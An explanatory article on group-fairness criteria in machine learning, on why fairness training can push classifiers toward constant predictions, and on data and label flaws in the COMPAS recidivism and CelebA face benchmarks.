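# COMPAS and CelebA as fairness benchmarks: why group-fairness training can push classifiers toward near-uniform predictions

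## What does group fairness ask of a classifier, and what counts as a near-uniform prediction?

Group fairness is a family of statistical requirements on classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into classes such as "likely to repay" and "unlikely to repay". Each requirement is that some rate, such as the share of applicants a program accepts, be the same for women as for men, or for Black applicants as for white ones. Researchers have published several hundred papers on ways to meet such requirements, and they test many of their methods on COMPAS, a set of criminal records from one Florida county, and some on CelebA, a large set of labelled celebrity photographs. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer is useless, but it meets many of these requirements because its rates are the same in every group. Training for group fairness can move a model toward giving everyone the same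 answer. Whether a particular model has done so depends on how "the same answer" is defined.

### Scores, thresholds and groups

A binary classifier takes the recorded facts about a case and returns one of two labels, 1 (positive) or 0 (negative). Most classifiers first give the case a score between 0 and 1, roughly an estimate of the chance that the true label is 1, then return 1 if the score is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The textbook chapter *Classification* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explains that the best threshold for an ideal score is 1/2 if both kinds of error are equally bad. If false positives are worse than false negatives, the threshold should be higher. A positive label is not necessarily good for the person who receives it. On COMPAS it usually marks a defendant who reoffended, so a false positive harms the defendant, whereas in hiring a false positive benefits the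 applicant.

Suppose a firm screens 1,000 applicants for an apprenticeship and predicts who would finish it. The applicants fall into two groups, A and B, based on a sensitive attribute such as gender or race. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Would finish, accepted (true positives) | 240 | 60 | 300 |
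| Would finish, rejected (false negatives) | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Would drop out, accepted (false positives) | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Would drop out, rejected (true negatives) | 240 | 270 | 510 |
| Base rate (share who would finish) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Positive rate (share accepted) | 0.50 | 0.225 | 0.39 |
| True positive rate (share of finishers accepted) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| False positive rate (share of dropouts accepted) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
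| Accuracy | 80% | 82.5% | 81% |

The base rate is a fact about the applicants, and no choice of classifier changes it. The other rates describe the classifier.

### The criteria and their gaps

Write Y for the true label, Ŷ for the label the classifier gives and G for the group. *Demographic parity* is the requirement that the positive rate be the same in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

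The firm accepts 50% of group A and 22.5% of group B, so the fairness gap is 0.275. The formula doesn't use true labels, which is convenient when no reliable ones exist but is also the main complaint against the criterion. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, pointed out that a firm could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each. They also noted that the criterion rules out perfect prediction whenever base rates differ. A firm that predicted perfectly would accept exactly the 300 finishers in A and the 100 in B, and its gap would be 0.25, only slightly smaller than that of the classifier in the table.

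Their alternative compares people who have the same true label. *Equal opportunity* is the requirement that the true positive rate be the same in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Of the applicants who would finish, four in five get a place if they belong to A and three in five if they belong to B, a gap of 0.20. *Equalized odds* adds the same demand for people whose true label is negative:

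P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

We now have two differences, 0.20 in true positive rates and 0.10 in false positive rates, and papers combine them in different ways. The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) gives both the sum (here 0.30) and half the sum (0.15). Another option is to take the larger difference, 0.20. The survey's versions add signed differences, which can cancel. If group B's false positive rate were 0.40 instead of 0.10, the sum would be zero even though the classifier treats the groups very differently. So "equalized odds gaps" from different papers are directly comparable only if they use the same formula.

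Of the 324 publications with experiments in that survey, 136 measured the demographic parity difference, about 90 equal opportunity and about 50 equalized odds. Nearly half (45%) reported a single fairness metric. That is thin, because closing one gap can open another. The rates hang together through an identity:

positive rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

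For group B this is 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.225, as in the table. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, set the two groups' positive rates equal in this identity and also hold their true and false positive rates equal. This leaves (difference in base rates) × (true positive rate − false positive rate) = 0. If the base rates differ, a classifier can therefore meet both demographic parity and equalized odds only if it accepts future dropouts at the same rate as future finishers, in which case its labels carry no information about who will finish.

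### Accuracy needs a floor

The firm's classifier labels 81% of applicants correctly. Rejecting everyone would give the correct label for 60%, since 600 of the 1,000 would drop out. That 60% is the *trivial accuracy*, which is the accuracy of the best constant classifier and equals the share of the more common label. Trivial accuracy can be very high. *Classification* gives the example of always predicting that a person will not die in traffic next year, which is almost always correct but provides no information about risk.

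The accuracy of always predicting a group's most common label can differ between groups when their base rates do. In the table, this trivial accuracy is 50% for group A and 75% for group B. The classifier is 80% accurate for A and 82.5% for B, so it beats a constant answer by 30 points in A but only 7.5 in B. Comparing only the classifier's two accuracies would wrongly suggest that it serves B at least as well as A.

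If the firm now rejects everyone in group B and keeps its decisions for group A unchanged, overall accuracy drops from 81% to 78%, a loss that many papers would describe as modest. But all 60 of the B applicants whom the firm had rightly accepted are rejected.

### Labels, scores and rates

"Uniform" can describe a classifier's labels, its scores, or merely its positive rates, and the difference matters a good deal for diagnosis.

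*Uniform labels* means that nearly everyone gets the same yes or no, though the underlying scores may still be well spread. If most finishers score between 0.30 and 0.45 and most dropouts between 0.05 and 0.20, a threshold of 0.5 rejects nearly everyone. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 separates finishers from dropouts almost perfectly, without retraining the model.

*Uniform scores* means that nearly everyone gets the same score, say 0.40, the overall base rate. At a threshold of 0.5, nearly everyone then gets the same label too. But if the scores are squeezed between 0.49 and 0.51, they fall on both sides of the threshold, and the labels can vary as much as before and even be mostly right. The usual way to check whether such scores still rank cases correctly is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative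 one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A model with a narrow band of scores and an AUC of 0.85 still ranks cases well, while an AUC near 0.5 means that it no longer distinguishes positive cases from negative ones.

A firm could also draw lots, accepting each applicant with the same probability. The labels then vary, but this still counts as uniform scoring because everyone has the same chance whatever their record. Bargh and colleagues give an example in which a hypothetical bank preselects mortgage applicants from two groups. One third of the 6,000 applicants in the first group would repay, as would one tenth of the 2,000 in the second. At one setting, the bank's classifier passes 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not, in both groups. Every gap is zero, and Bargh and colleagues describe the setting as fair by all of their measures. From their counts, the classifier is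 right 59% of the time, while the bank would be right 72.5% of the time if it turned everyone down.

*Equal positive rates* means demographic parity, which a classifier can satisfy without collapsing. At another setting, the same bank again passes 30% of each group but now passes 70% of the repayers in both. Accuracy is 8.5 points above the trivial figure. The false positive rates are 10% in one group and nearly 26% in the other, so the setting fails equalized odds. Still, the bank is choosing among people within each group, so a report of "uniform acceptance across groups" based on such evidence does not identify a fault in the model.

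A collapse can also occur in only one group. The apprenticeship firm that rejects all of B has uniform labels in B and ordinary ones in A, which produces a demographic parity gap of 0.50 and an equal opportunity gap of 0.80. Fairness training does not necessarily prevent one-group collapses, because some of them satisfy equal opportunity. If the firm accepts everyone in B, and in A accepts all 300 finishers and 200 of the 300 dropouts, the true positive rate is 1 in both groups and the equal opportunity gap is zero, even though being in B guarantees acceptance. Exact demographic parity rules out a collapse in only one group, since a positive rate of 0 or 1 in one group requires the same rate in the other. Approximate parity does not always rule it out. With a permitted gap of 0.05, a firm can accept 5% of A and nobody from B.

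There is no natural cut-off for calling predictions "near-uniform." A good classifier for a condition with a base rate of 3% will correctly predict a negative result for almost everyone. A model's predictions are therefore best compared with the base rate and with the same model's predictions before a fairness term was added.

### Penalties and constraints

Ordinary training (empirical risk minimization) adjusts a model's parameters θ to make the average loss L(θ) on the training examples as small as possible, where the loss is a number that grows as the score moves away from the true label. Groups do not enter into it. Fairness training brings them in, usually in one of two forms:

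penalty: minimize L(θ) + λ × gap(θ)

constraint: minimize L(θ) subject to gap(θ) ≤ ε

Neither form works directly with the gaps computed above, because those gaps depend on yes-or-no decisions. The decisions stay fixed under small changes in θ and then jump when a case crosses the threshold, so gradient descent, which improves a model by many small downhill steps, has no slope to follow. Training therefore uses a surrogate, a smooth substitute for the gap that replaces decisions with scores. Surrogates can be poor approximations of the real gap. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a penalty for equalized odds, taken from earlier work by Padala and Gujar, that divides each group's errors by the size of the whole group instead of by the number of people who could have suffered that error. In the apprenticeship table, with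 labels in place of scores, the half of the penalty that concerns missed finishers compares 60/600 for group A with 40/400 for group B. Both equal 0.10, so this half of the penalty is zero even though the true positive rates differ by 0.20.

The weight λ controls how strongly training penalizes the gap, while the limit ε sets the largest gap allowed. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who have a firm requirement should therefore state it as a constraint. They show the problem with penalties in a toy example, which minimizes cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below some limit. For any weight under 1, the penalized solution is x = π/2, where sin x is largest, whatever the limit. For any weight over 1, it is x = 0, where sin x is zero. No weight gives the constrained solution, which lies between the two. If a fairness problem has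 a trade-off curve of that shape, raising λ will have no effect until it passes a threshold, and will then shrink the gap far more than required.

They also tried a classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to reach 70%. Of 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, the 14 smallest left the average near 50% and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. A Lagrangian method, which raises the weight during training when the model violates the limit and lowers it when there is slack, reached the target at 15 of 20 settings, with 84% accuracy compared with 74% for the nearest penalty. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a weight that works, and that a model can satisfy a limit on its training data but violate it on new cases. A constant classifier also satisfies any ε, even zero, so a constraint can control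 the gap between groups but doesn't guarantee that predictions won't collapse.

### Why two or three datasets matter so much

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes a benchmark as a dataset split into a training part, which researchers can use however they like, and a test part, on which they rank the resulting models. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), researchers justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best earlier result on a relevant benchmark.

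In fairness research, that case usually rests on very few datasets. Among the publications covered in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, the most common number of datasets is two, the average is 2.7, and 90% use four or fewer. Adult, a table of US census records from 1994, appears in 77% of the publications, and COMPAS appears in 51%. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) reviewed 558 articles from 2014 to mid-2021 and found 81 that used COMPAS and 16 that used CelebA, while more than a hundred other datasets appeared only once. This pattern reinforces itself because newcomers who want to compare their results with earlier papers have to use the same datasets.

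Results from a couple of datasets do not generalize well to others. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) ran seven fairness methods and an unmodified baseline on 136 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, drawn from 44 datasets, training 5,440 models. The ranking of the methods varied across combinations, and none was consistently best. Methods often changed a metric by no more than 0.01. One of the better-ranked methods, which learns a new representation of the data before training, sometimes failed, in some cases because its rebalancing step collapsed the labels.

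## How did COMPAS become a fairness benchmark, and what is wrong with its data?

COMPAS is a commercial tool for predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. Fairness researchers use the same name for a file of criminal records that journalists assembled in 2016 to test the tool. Results "on COMPAS" nearly always come from this file, which researchers use to train their own classifiers to predict who will be arrested again.

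### The tool and the investigation

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, a company now called Equivant, developed the tool in the 1990s. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, defendants answer 137 questions after arrest, such as whether a parent has ever been in jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. The software uses a formula that Equivant keeps secret to turn the answers into scores from 1 to 10. It labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

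Judges consult risk scores at many stages of a case, starting with setting bond, as ProPublica's *Machine Bias* described in 2016. US courts have consulted COMPAS for more than a million defendants, according to *Psychological AI*. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, provided the scores come with a warning about their limitations. US courts still use COMPAS in 2026.

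ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, published *Machine Bias* and explained its method in a companion piece, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters chose Broward County, Florida, because it is large, uses COMPAS in pretrial release decisions, and is in a state with strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial, then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. They checked 400 cases by hand and found that 3.75% of the matches were wrong. They counted people as recidivists if they were booked into jail for a new offence within two years of the assessment, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date.

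For the main comparison, they counted both medium and high scores as predictions of rearrest. The accuracy figures in the last row come from a later reanalysis of the same counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (rearrested within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
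| Share rearrested among those flagged | 63% | 59% |
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 67.0% |

The false negative rate (1 minus the true positive rate) is here the share of rearrested defendants whom the tool had scored low. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have received a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

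Northpointe replied that ProPublica had picked the wrong comparison. A judge who sees a high score needs to know how likely the defendant is to be rearrested, and that likelihood was about the same for both races (63% and 59%). It also objected that ProPublica had left out the tool's accuracy by race, which was similar too. In a separate rejoinder, Flores and colleagues found the scores well calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score were rearrested at about the same rate whatever their race.

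### Why both sides could be right

The share of flagged people who turn out to be true positives is the *positive predictive value* (PPV), and *predictive parity* is the requirement that it be the same in every group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that Northpointe's criterion and ProPublica's cannot both hold when base rates differ, apart from degenerate cases. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The tool correctly flags p × N × (1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. Each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones on average. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N people who will not be rearrested gives the false positive rate:

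FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different p, their false positive rates have to differ. If the tool had given white defendants in Broward the same PPV and FNR as Black defendants, the white false positive rate would have been 27.5% by the formula, still 17 points below the Black rate. By this estimate, the difference in base rates accounts for most of the 21-point gap that ProPublica found, and no cutoff would remove the conflict between equal PPV and equal error rates. Chouldechova found large gaps in error rates even when only scores above 7 counted as high risk.

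Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores, before anyone applies a threshold. They asked for three things at once:

- calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 0.3, 30% are positive;
- balance for the negative class: people whose true label is negative have the same average score in both groups;
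- balance for the positive class: the same for people whose true label is positive.

Call the average score of the negatives x and that of the positives y. The two balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

(1 − p) × x + p × y = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

When the groups have different values of p, the same x and y can satisfy the equation for both groups only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. When the groups have the same p, other solutions exist, including x = y = p, where everyone gets the base rate as a score. Kleinberg and colleagues remark that this solution is not very informative, but it meets all three conditions. They also show that the conditions can hold approximately only if the data come close to allowing perfect prediction or to having equal base rates.

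The two theorems turned a dispute about one county's software into a general mathematical problem that was plainly visible in a public dataset. Neither theorem settles which criterion a court should care about. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a way to resolve the conflict.

### From news story to benchmark

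COMPAS could become a fairness benchmark because ProPublica put its data files online. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) describes it as perhaps the most widely used dataset in algorithmic fairness. Fabris and colleagues counted it as the second most used, after the census dataset Adult. They think it is basically suitable as a benchmark because it comes from a real human process, records sensitive attributes, and has different base rates across groups. Because the base rates differ, the data can be used to test methods that trade accuracy for parity.

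Publishing practices in computer science have kept COMPAS in use. In *It’s COMPASlicated* (2021), a critique by computer scientists and criminal justice specialists, Bao, Zhou and colleagues point out that authors sometimes run new experiments in the week or less that a conference allows for answering reviewers. That favours any free dataset that describes people and records their race. Leaving out a dataset that earlier papers used is "a dangerous gamble", since reviewers may reject a paper for lack of comparison. For example, *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) sets out and accepts the objections of Bao and colleagues, but still reports results on the dataset because the method it improves on had been tested on COMPAS.

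### One name, several files

Between the sheriff's records and a typical experiment lie several rounds of deletion, and papers stop at different rounds.

ProPublica's pretrial file has 11,757 people. When the reporters built the two-year data, they dropped the people with the last 756 identification numbers, and Barenstein could find no reason for it. The reporters also removed people who had no arrest or case record that they could link to the score. The full file had 719 such people, of whom 670 remained after the first cut, and removing them left 10,331.

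The next step was to keep only people whose two-year outcome was known, which reduced the file from 10,331 people to the 7,214 used for the error rates above. This step kept all but two of the 3,473 people who had been rearrested at some point, but only 3,743 of the 6,858 who had not. The imbalance points to an error that Barenstein later traced.

For its regression models, ProPublica also needed details of the original charge, so it kept only people with an arrest or charge date within 30 days of the assessment. That left 6,172 people, including 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants. Many fairness methods handle only two groups, so researchers can discard everyone else, which leaves 5,278. Chouldechova also kept only Black and white defendants but did not apply the 30-day filter, which left 6,150. *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria* (2021) used a version that other researchers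 had prepared, with 6,167 people.

Studies also differ in which columns they use. The full file has 52, and *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) found missing values in 88.6% of its rows. Researchers usually select age, sex, race, the number of prior offences, three counts of juvenile offences (felonies, misdemeanours and others) and whether the current charge is a felony or a misdemeanour. The label is normally rearrest within two years. Race is the usual sensitive attribute, and sex is an alternative, although 81% of the 6,172 people are men. Some researchers add the written description of the charge, which takes so many values that leaving it out cut the table in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria* from 403 columns to 14. The data omits most of the COMPAS questionnaire, so these models have much less information than COMPAS had.

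Even the label can change without notice. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* reports 3,471 cases of "2-year recidivism" among the 7,214 people, but that is the file's count of people rearrested at any time. The two-year count is 3,251.

The trivial accuracies below follow from the published counts by simple division.

| Version | People | Rearrested | Base rate | Trivial accuracy |
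|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year file | 7,214 | 3,251 | 45.1% | 54.9% |
| Same people, rearrest at any time | 7,214 | 3,471 | 48.1% | 51.9% |
| With the 30-day filter | 6,172 | 2,809 | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| Black and white defendants only, no filter | 6,150 | 2,867 | 46.6% | 53.4% |
| Barenstein's corrected file | 6,216 | 2,253 | 36.2% | 63.8% |

A classifier with 65% accuracy is 13 points better than always predicting the same label in one row of this table, and barely one point better in another. Fairness gaps are also hard to compare, because the groups are Black and white defendants in one paper, but Black defendants and everyone else in another.

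*Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) measured how much such choices matter on a different dataset, a Portuguese bank's marketing records, which nine articles had prepared in seven different ways. When the researchers trained models on each version, the models' ranking by predictive performance stayed roughly the same, but their ranking by equalized odds changed a great deal. Results on COMPAS may be just as sensitive to how the data is prepared. Fabris and colleagues note that COMPAS has no standard preparation beyond ProPublica's own, which they consider inadequate.

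### The 998 people who should not be there

ProPublica's criminal records ended on 1 April 2016. Nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 could have been followed for two years, so the two-year file should include none of them. Barenstein plotted the assessment dates and found that the file included people assessed through the end of December 2014.

The cause was ProPublica's rule for including people, which kept anyone who had at least two years of recorded freedom after the assessment or was rearrested within two years. Suppose two defendants were assessed in September 2014, and one was rearrested that December while the other was never rearrested. The rule keeps the first but drops the second, who has only 19 months of records by April 2016. As a result, among people assessed less than two years before the records ended, the dataset includes only those who were rearrested.

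Barenstein counted 998 people assessed after the cutoff, and every one of them is a recidivist. Removing them changes the totals as follows:

- people: 7,214 − 998 = 6,216
- rearrested within two years: 3,251 − 998 = 2,253
- not rearrested within two years: 3,963, as before
- base rate: from 3,251/7,214 = 45.1% to 2,253/6,216 = 36.2%

The lower figure is robust. The rate is between 35% and 38% in each quarter from the start of 2013 to March 2014, then jumps to 99% and 100%. Moving the cutoff back to January 2014, to allow for time spent in custody, gives 36.3%.

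Correcting the data barely changes the racial gaps in error rates that ProPublica reported. The false positive rate stays the same because it involves only people who were not rearrested, and the correction removes none of them. The false negative rate hardly moves because the 998 recidivists it removes had much the same spread of scores as the others. Northpointe's side of the argument looks slightly weaker after the correction. The share rearrested among flagged defendants falls from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants, so the difference grows from about four points to six. Northpointe had used the same faulty file in its reply and had not noticed the problem.

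The error is more serious for anyone training a new classifier. Fabris and colleagues list it as data leakage, meaning that a column reveals the label. A model given the assessment date can label all 998 correctly without learning anything about crime. Even without the date, the model learns from a population in which rearrest is about a quarter more common than it should be. The 30-day filter doesn't fix this, since the base rate among the 6,172 is still 45.5%. Two years after Barenstein's paper, *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* described that version as "fairly balanced" between the two labels, though much of that balance comes from the error.

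### How little room there is above a constant answer

Barenstein judged that the error might have limited practical importance, since Northpointe is unlikely to have made a similar mistake when it developed the score. The correction also barely changes COMPAS's measured accuracy, which is 65.4% in the published file and 65.8% in the corrected one. However, it raises trivial accuracy, which Barenstein does not report but which follows from the counts. Predicting that nobody will be rearrested is right for 3,963 people in both files, which is 54.9% of the published file and 63.8% of the corrected one. COMPAS's margin over this constant prediction therefore shrinks from about ten percentage points to about two, or from 753 people to 130.

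The appendix to *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* has tables by race, so the same calculation can be done for each group. The trivial accuracies are again calculated from the counts.

| | Published: constant answer | Published: COMPAS | Corrected: constant answer | Corrected: COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 54.9% | 65.4% | 63.8% | 65.8% |
| Black defendants | 51.4% | 63.8% | 57.2% | 62.4% |
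| White defendants | 60.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% | 68.9% |

For white defendants in the corrected file, the tool does slightly worse than predicting "no rearrest" every time. In the published file, just over half of Black defendants were rearrested, so the most accurate constant prediction is "yes" for them and "no" for white defendants. The most accurate classifier that uses only race would therefore flag every Black defendant and no white defendants. In the corrected file, the base rates are 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants, so the most accurate race-only classifier would flag no one in either group. The gap between the base rates is nearly the same in both files, at 12 to 13 points. This classifier treats the two groups equally in the corrected file only because the rate for Black defendants is no longer above one half.

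The two-point margin understates what COMPAS scores can do. It depends on counting every score of 5 or more as a prediction of rearrest, and that cutoff is too low for a population in which rearrest is less common. Barenstein estimated by eye that recidivists begin to outnumber non-recidivists at a score of about 5.3 in the published file and 6.9 in the corrected one. A higher cutoff would raise accuracy. The correction also barely changes how well the score ranks people, since the ROC curves for the two files are almost identical. But the ranking was mediocre to begin with, as ProPublica found that the 1-to-10 score put pairs of defendants in the right order about 66% of the time.

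Other predictors on the same data do about as well. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, a replication of earlier work by Dressel and Farid, COMPAS was right 65% of the time and the researchers' logistic regression (a weighted sum of features, converted to a probability) was right 68% of the time. Study participants who learned after each answer whether they had been right reached 64%, and those who did not reached 62%. These results give no reason to expect that a more sophisticated model would reach 80%. A new model trained on the corrected file might beat the constant answer by more than COMPAS does, but the constant answer is right nine percentage points more often on that file than on the original.

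Suppose fairness training lowers a model's accuracy on the published file from 68% to 58%. A constant answer would be right 54.9% of the time, so the model has lost about three quarters of its advantage over a constant answer. A reader used to other benchmarks may find a ten-point loss tolerable without realizing that even a total collapse would lower accuracy by only 13 points.

### What the labels leave out

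Barenstein's error is easy to fix. Bao and colleagues describe problems that are not, because they lie in what the records measure.

The label is rearrest, but courts are concerned with reoffending. Police do not catch everyone, and how many they catch depends on where they patrol and whom they stop. Suppose 400 people reoffend in each of two groups of 1,000. Police patrol the first group's neighbourhoods more heavily and rearrest 300 of its reoffenders, against 200 in the second group. The recorded base rates are 30% and 20%, although the true rate is 40% in both groups. A classifier that predicted rearrest perfectly would have no equalized odds gap on the recorded labels, yet it would flag 75% of actual reoffenders in the first group and 50% in the second. Using only violent crime does not solve the problem, since Bao and colleagues cite work by Fogliato and colleagues in which the chance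 that a violent offence led to arrest still varied with race. Some criminologists supplement arrest records by asking people about their own offending, but the Broward file has no such data, so there is no way to estimate how wrong its labels are.

The features have the same weakness, since past arrests are among the main predictors and reflect past policing. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who said that three arrests on a Black man's record suggested only that he had been living in the city, while three on a white man's suggested that he was really bad news. A classifier that weights arrests the same way for everyone treats those two records alike. Age, another strong predictor, is slightly wrong for everyone because ProPublica calculated it as of April 2016, when it collected the data, instead of at the assessment.

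The race labels come from the sheriff's office. The categories treat Hispanic as a race, though official US statistics treat it as an ethnicity, and they omit Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. In other criminal justice data, Lum and colleagues found that officers recorded the same person's race inconsistently, except for people they had recorded as Black. Dropping everyone outside the two largest groups avoids some of these problems but excludes about 15% of the defendants.

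The data also has a selective labels problem. A defendant in jail has little opportunity to be arrested for a new crime, so the file shows what happened to people whom judges released but gives little evidence of what detained people would have done if free. Judges do not release people at random, and some saw the COMPAS score before deciding. According to Fabris and colleagues, the file does not clearly show who was detained before trial. ProPublica tried to account for custody by subtracting time behind bars, but it required two full years of freedom only for people who were not rearrested. As a result, among people who served long sentences, those who were soon rearrested are in the data, while those who were not rearrested are likely to be missing.

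Follow-up periods are therefore unequal even in Barenstein's version. They are also too long for evaluating a pretrial score. Bao and colleagues note that such a score is meant to cover the time until the case ends, and many arrests in a two-year window come after that.

Another problem is how researchers use the data. Bao and colleagues report that some experiments on equal opportunity treat a high-risk label as the outcome a defendant would want, simply because it is the "positive" one. In those experiments, equal opportunity means that the classifier correctly flags the same share of future rearrestees in each group. It does not limit the gap in false positive rates, which was the focus of ProPublica's story.

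## What does CelebA test, and how do its labels and small groups distort the result?

CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. Each photograph has 40 yes-or-no labels, such as "Smiling", "Eyeglasses" and "Male". Researchers use it to test whether a fairness method that works on a small table of data like COMPAS also works on a deep neural network that classifies images.

### A face dataset with a gender column

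Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, built CelebA at the Chinese University of Hong Kong to train a system that recognizes facial attributes. One network located the face in a photograph, a second turned it into features, and a simple classifier for each attribute then predicted whether it was present. The photographs came from an earlier collection, CelebFaces, and "a professional labeling company" supplied the more than eight million labels. Liu and colleagues divided the images by person, so nobody in the test photographs also appears in the training set. The standard split has 162,770 images for training, 19,867 for validation (choosing settings) and 19,962 for testing.

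CelebA was not built for fairness research, but it had most of what fairness researchers needed. It is free, it is large enough to train deep networks, and some of its columns can serve as sensitive attributes. Fabris and colleagues list gender, age and skin tone. Researchers added skin tone for *Fairness GAN* (2018) by rating one photograph of each celebrity on a six-step skin-type scale and copying the rating to that person's other images. Many attributes also correlate with gender, so their base rates differ between men and women, which gives a fairness method a gap to close. For example, Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, measured a correlation of −0.79 between "Wearing Lipstick" and "Male".

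A typical experiment uses "Male" as the sensitive attribute and trains a network to predict another label, often smiling, attractive or blond hair. The last two columns of this table come from an audit by Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*. The first column is derived from published counts, some of which cover only part of the dataset.

| Attribute | Share of the commoner label | Disagreements between two annotators, 1,000 images | Contradictory labels, 5,068 pairs of duplicates |
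|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 50% | 141 | 196 |
| Attractive | 51% | 377 | 482 |
| Blond Hair | 85% | 101 | 112 |
| Male | 58% | 23 | 12 |

A model that collapses to a constant answer is easy to spot when the target label is smiling or attractive, because its accuracy falls to about 50%. With blond hair as the target, the collapse can look like a moderate drop in accuracy, since answering "not blond" for every image is right 85% of the time.

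### Who assigned the labels, and how well?

*Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* (2017), a study of automated beauty contests that drew on emails with Liu, describes how CelebA was labelled. Fifty paid men and women aged 20 to 30 from mainland China did the work over three months. The study estimates that each made about 50 decisions a minute, which would explain a lot of errors, but the arithmetic looks wrong. Fifty people working eight hours a day for 90 days would work 36,000 hours in total. To label every image once, each would need to label fewer than six images an hour, or make about four decisions a minute. The higher figure would require about twelve people to label every image, and nothing in the study suggests that happened.

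CelebA's labels are unreliable. Wu and colleagues had two people independently label 1,000 random CelebA images for all 40 attributes. The two agreed on at least 95% of the images for only 12 attributes, including eyeglasses (3 disagreements) and "Male" (23). None of the three usual prediction targets is among the 12. For high cheekbones, pointy nose and oval face, they disagreed on 512, 490 and 466 images, roughly as many as if they had tossed coins. *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (2024) classes smiling as objective and blond hair as semi-subjective, yet Wu's annotators disagreed more often about smiling.

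That experiment measures how well people can agree about an attribute. To check the labels that come with CelebA, Wu and colleagues looked for copies of the same photograph that differ only in brightness or other editing, and so should have identical labels. They found 5,068 pairs. Every attribute had some contradictions, from 10 pairs for eyeglasses to 860 for pointy nose. The "Attractive" label changed between copies in nearly one pair in ten. Blond hair had 112 contradictions, though most of the pairs show nobody with blond hair. Of the 1,606 images in these pairs with the "blond" label, 7% have a duplicate without it.

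Wu and colleagues then audited the 12 attributes on which people can agree, checking at least 500 images for each value of each label. Error rates differed widely between a label's two values. About 43% of people labeled "Bald" were not bald, while only 0.4% of those without the label were bald. For "Mouth Slightly Open", 21% of the "no" labels were wrong but under 2% of the "yes" labels were. They corrected this attribute throughout the dataset, partly by hand and partly with classifiers, which raised the share of open mouths from 48% to 63%. Four networks trained on the original labels were about 94% accurate on the original test labels but only 85% to 86% accurate on the corrected ones, so about eight or nine points of their apparent accuracy came from reproducing the annotators' mistakes.

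*Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) reports a manual check of 100 random CelebA images, in which 15 were judged to be mislabelled. That rate would mean about 30,000 mislabelled images in the whole set.

Wu and colleagues don't report whether the label errors are more common for one gender, which is the most important thing to know for a fairness test. If the labels for men are noisier than those for women, a model will appear to make more mistakes on men even if its true accuracy is the same for both. A fairness method may then "correct" a gap that exists only in the labels.

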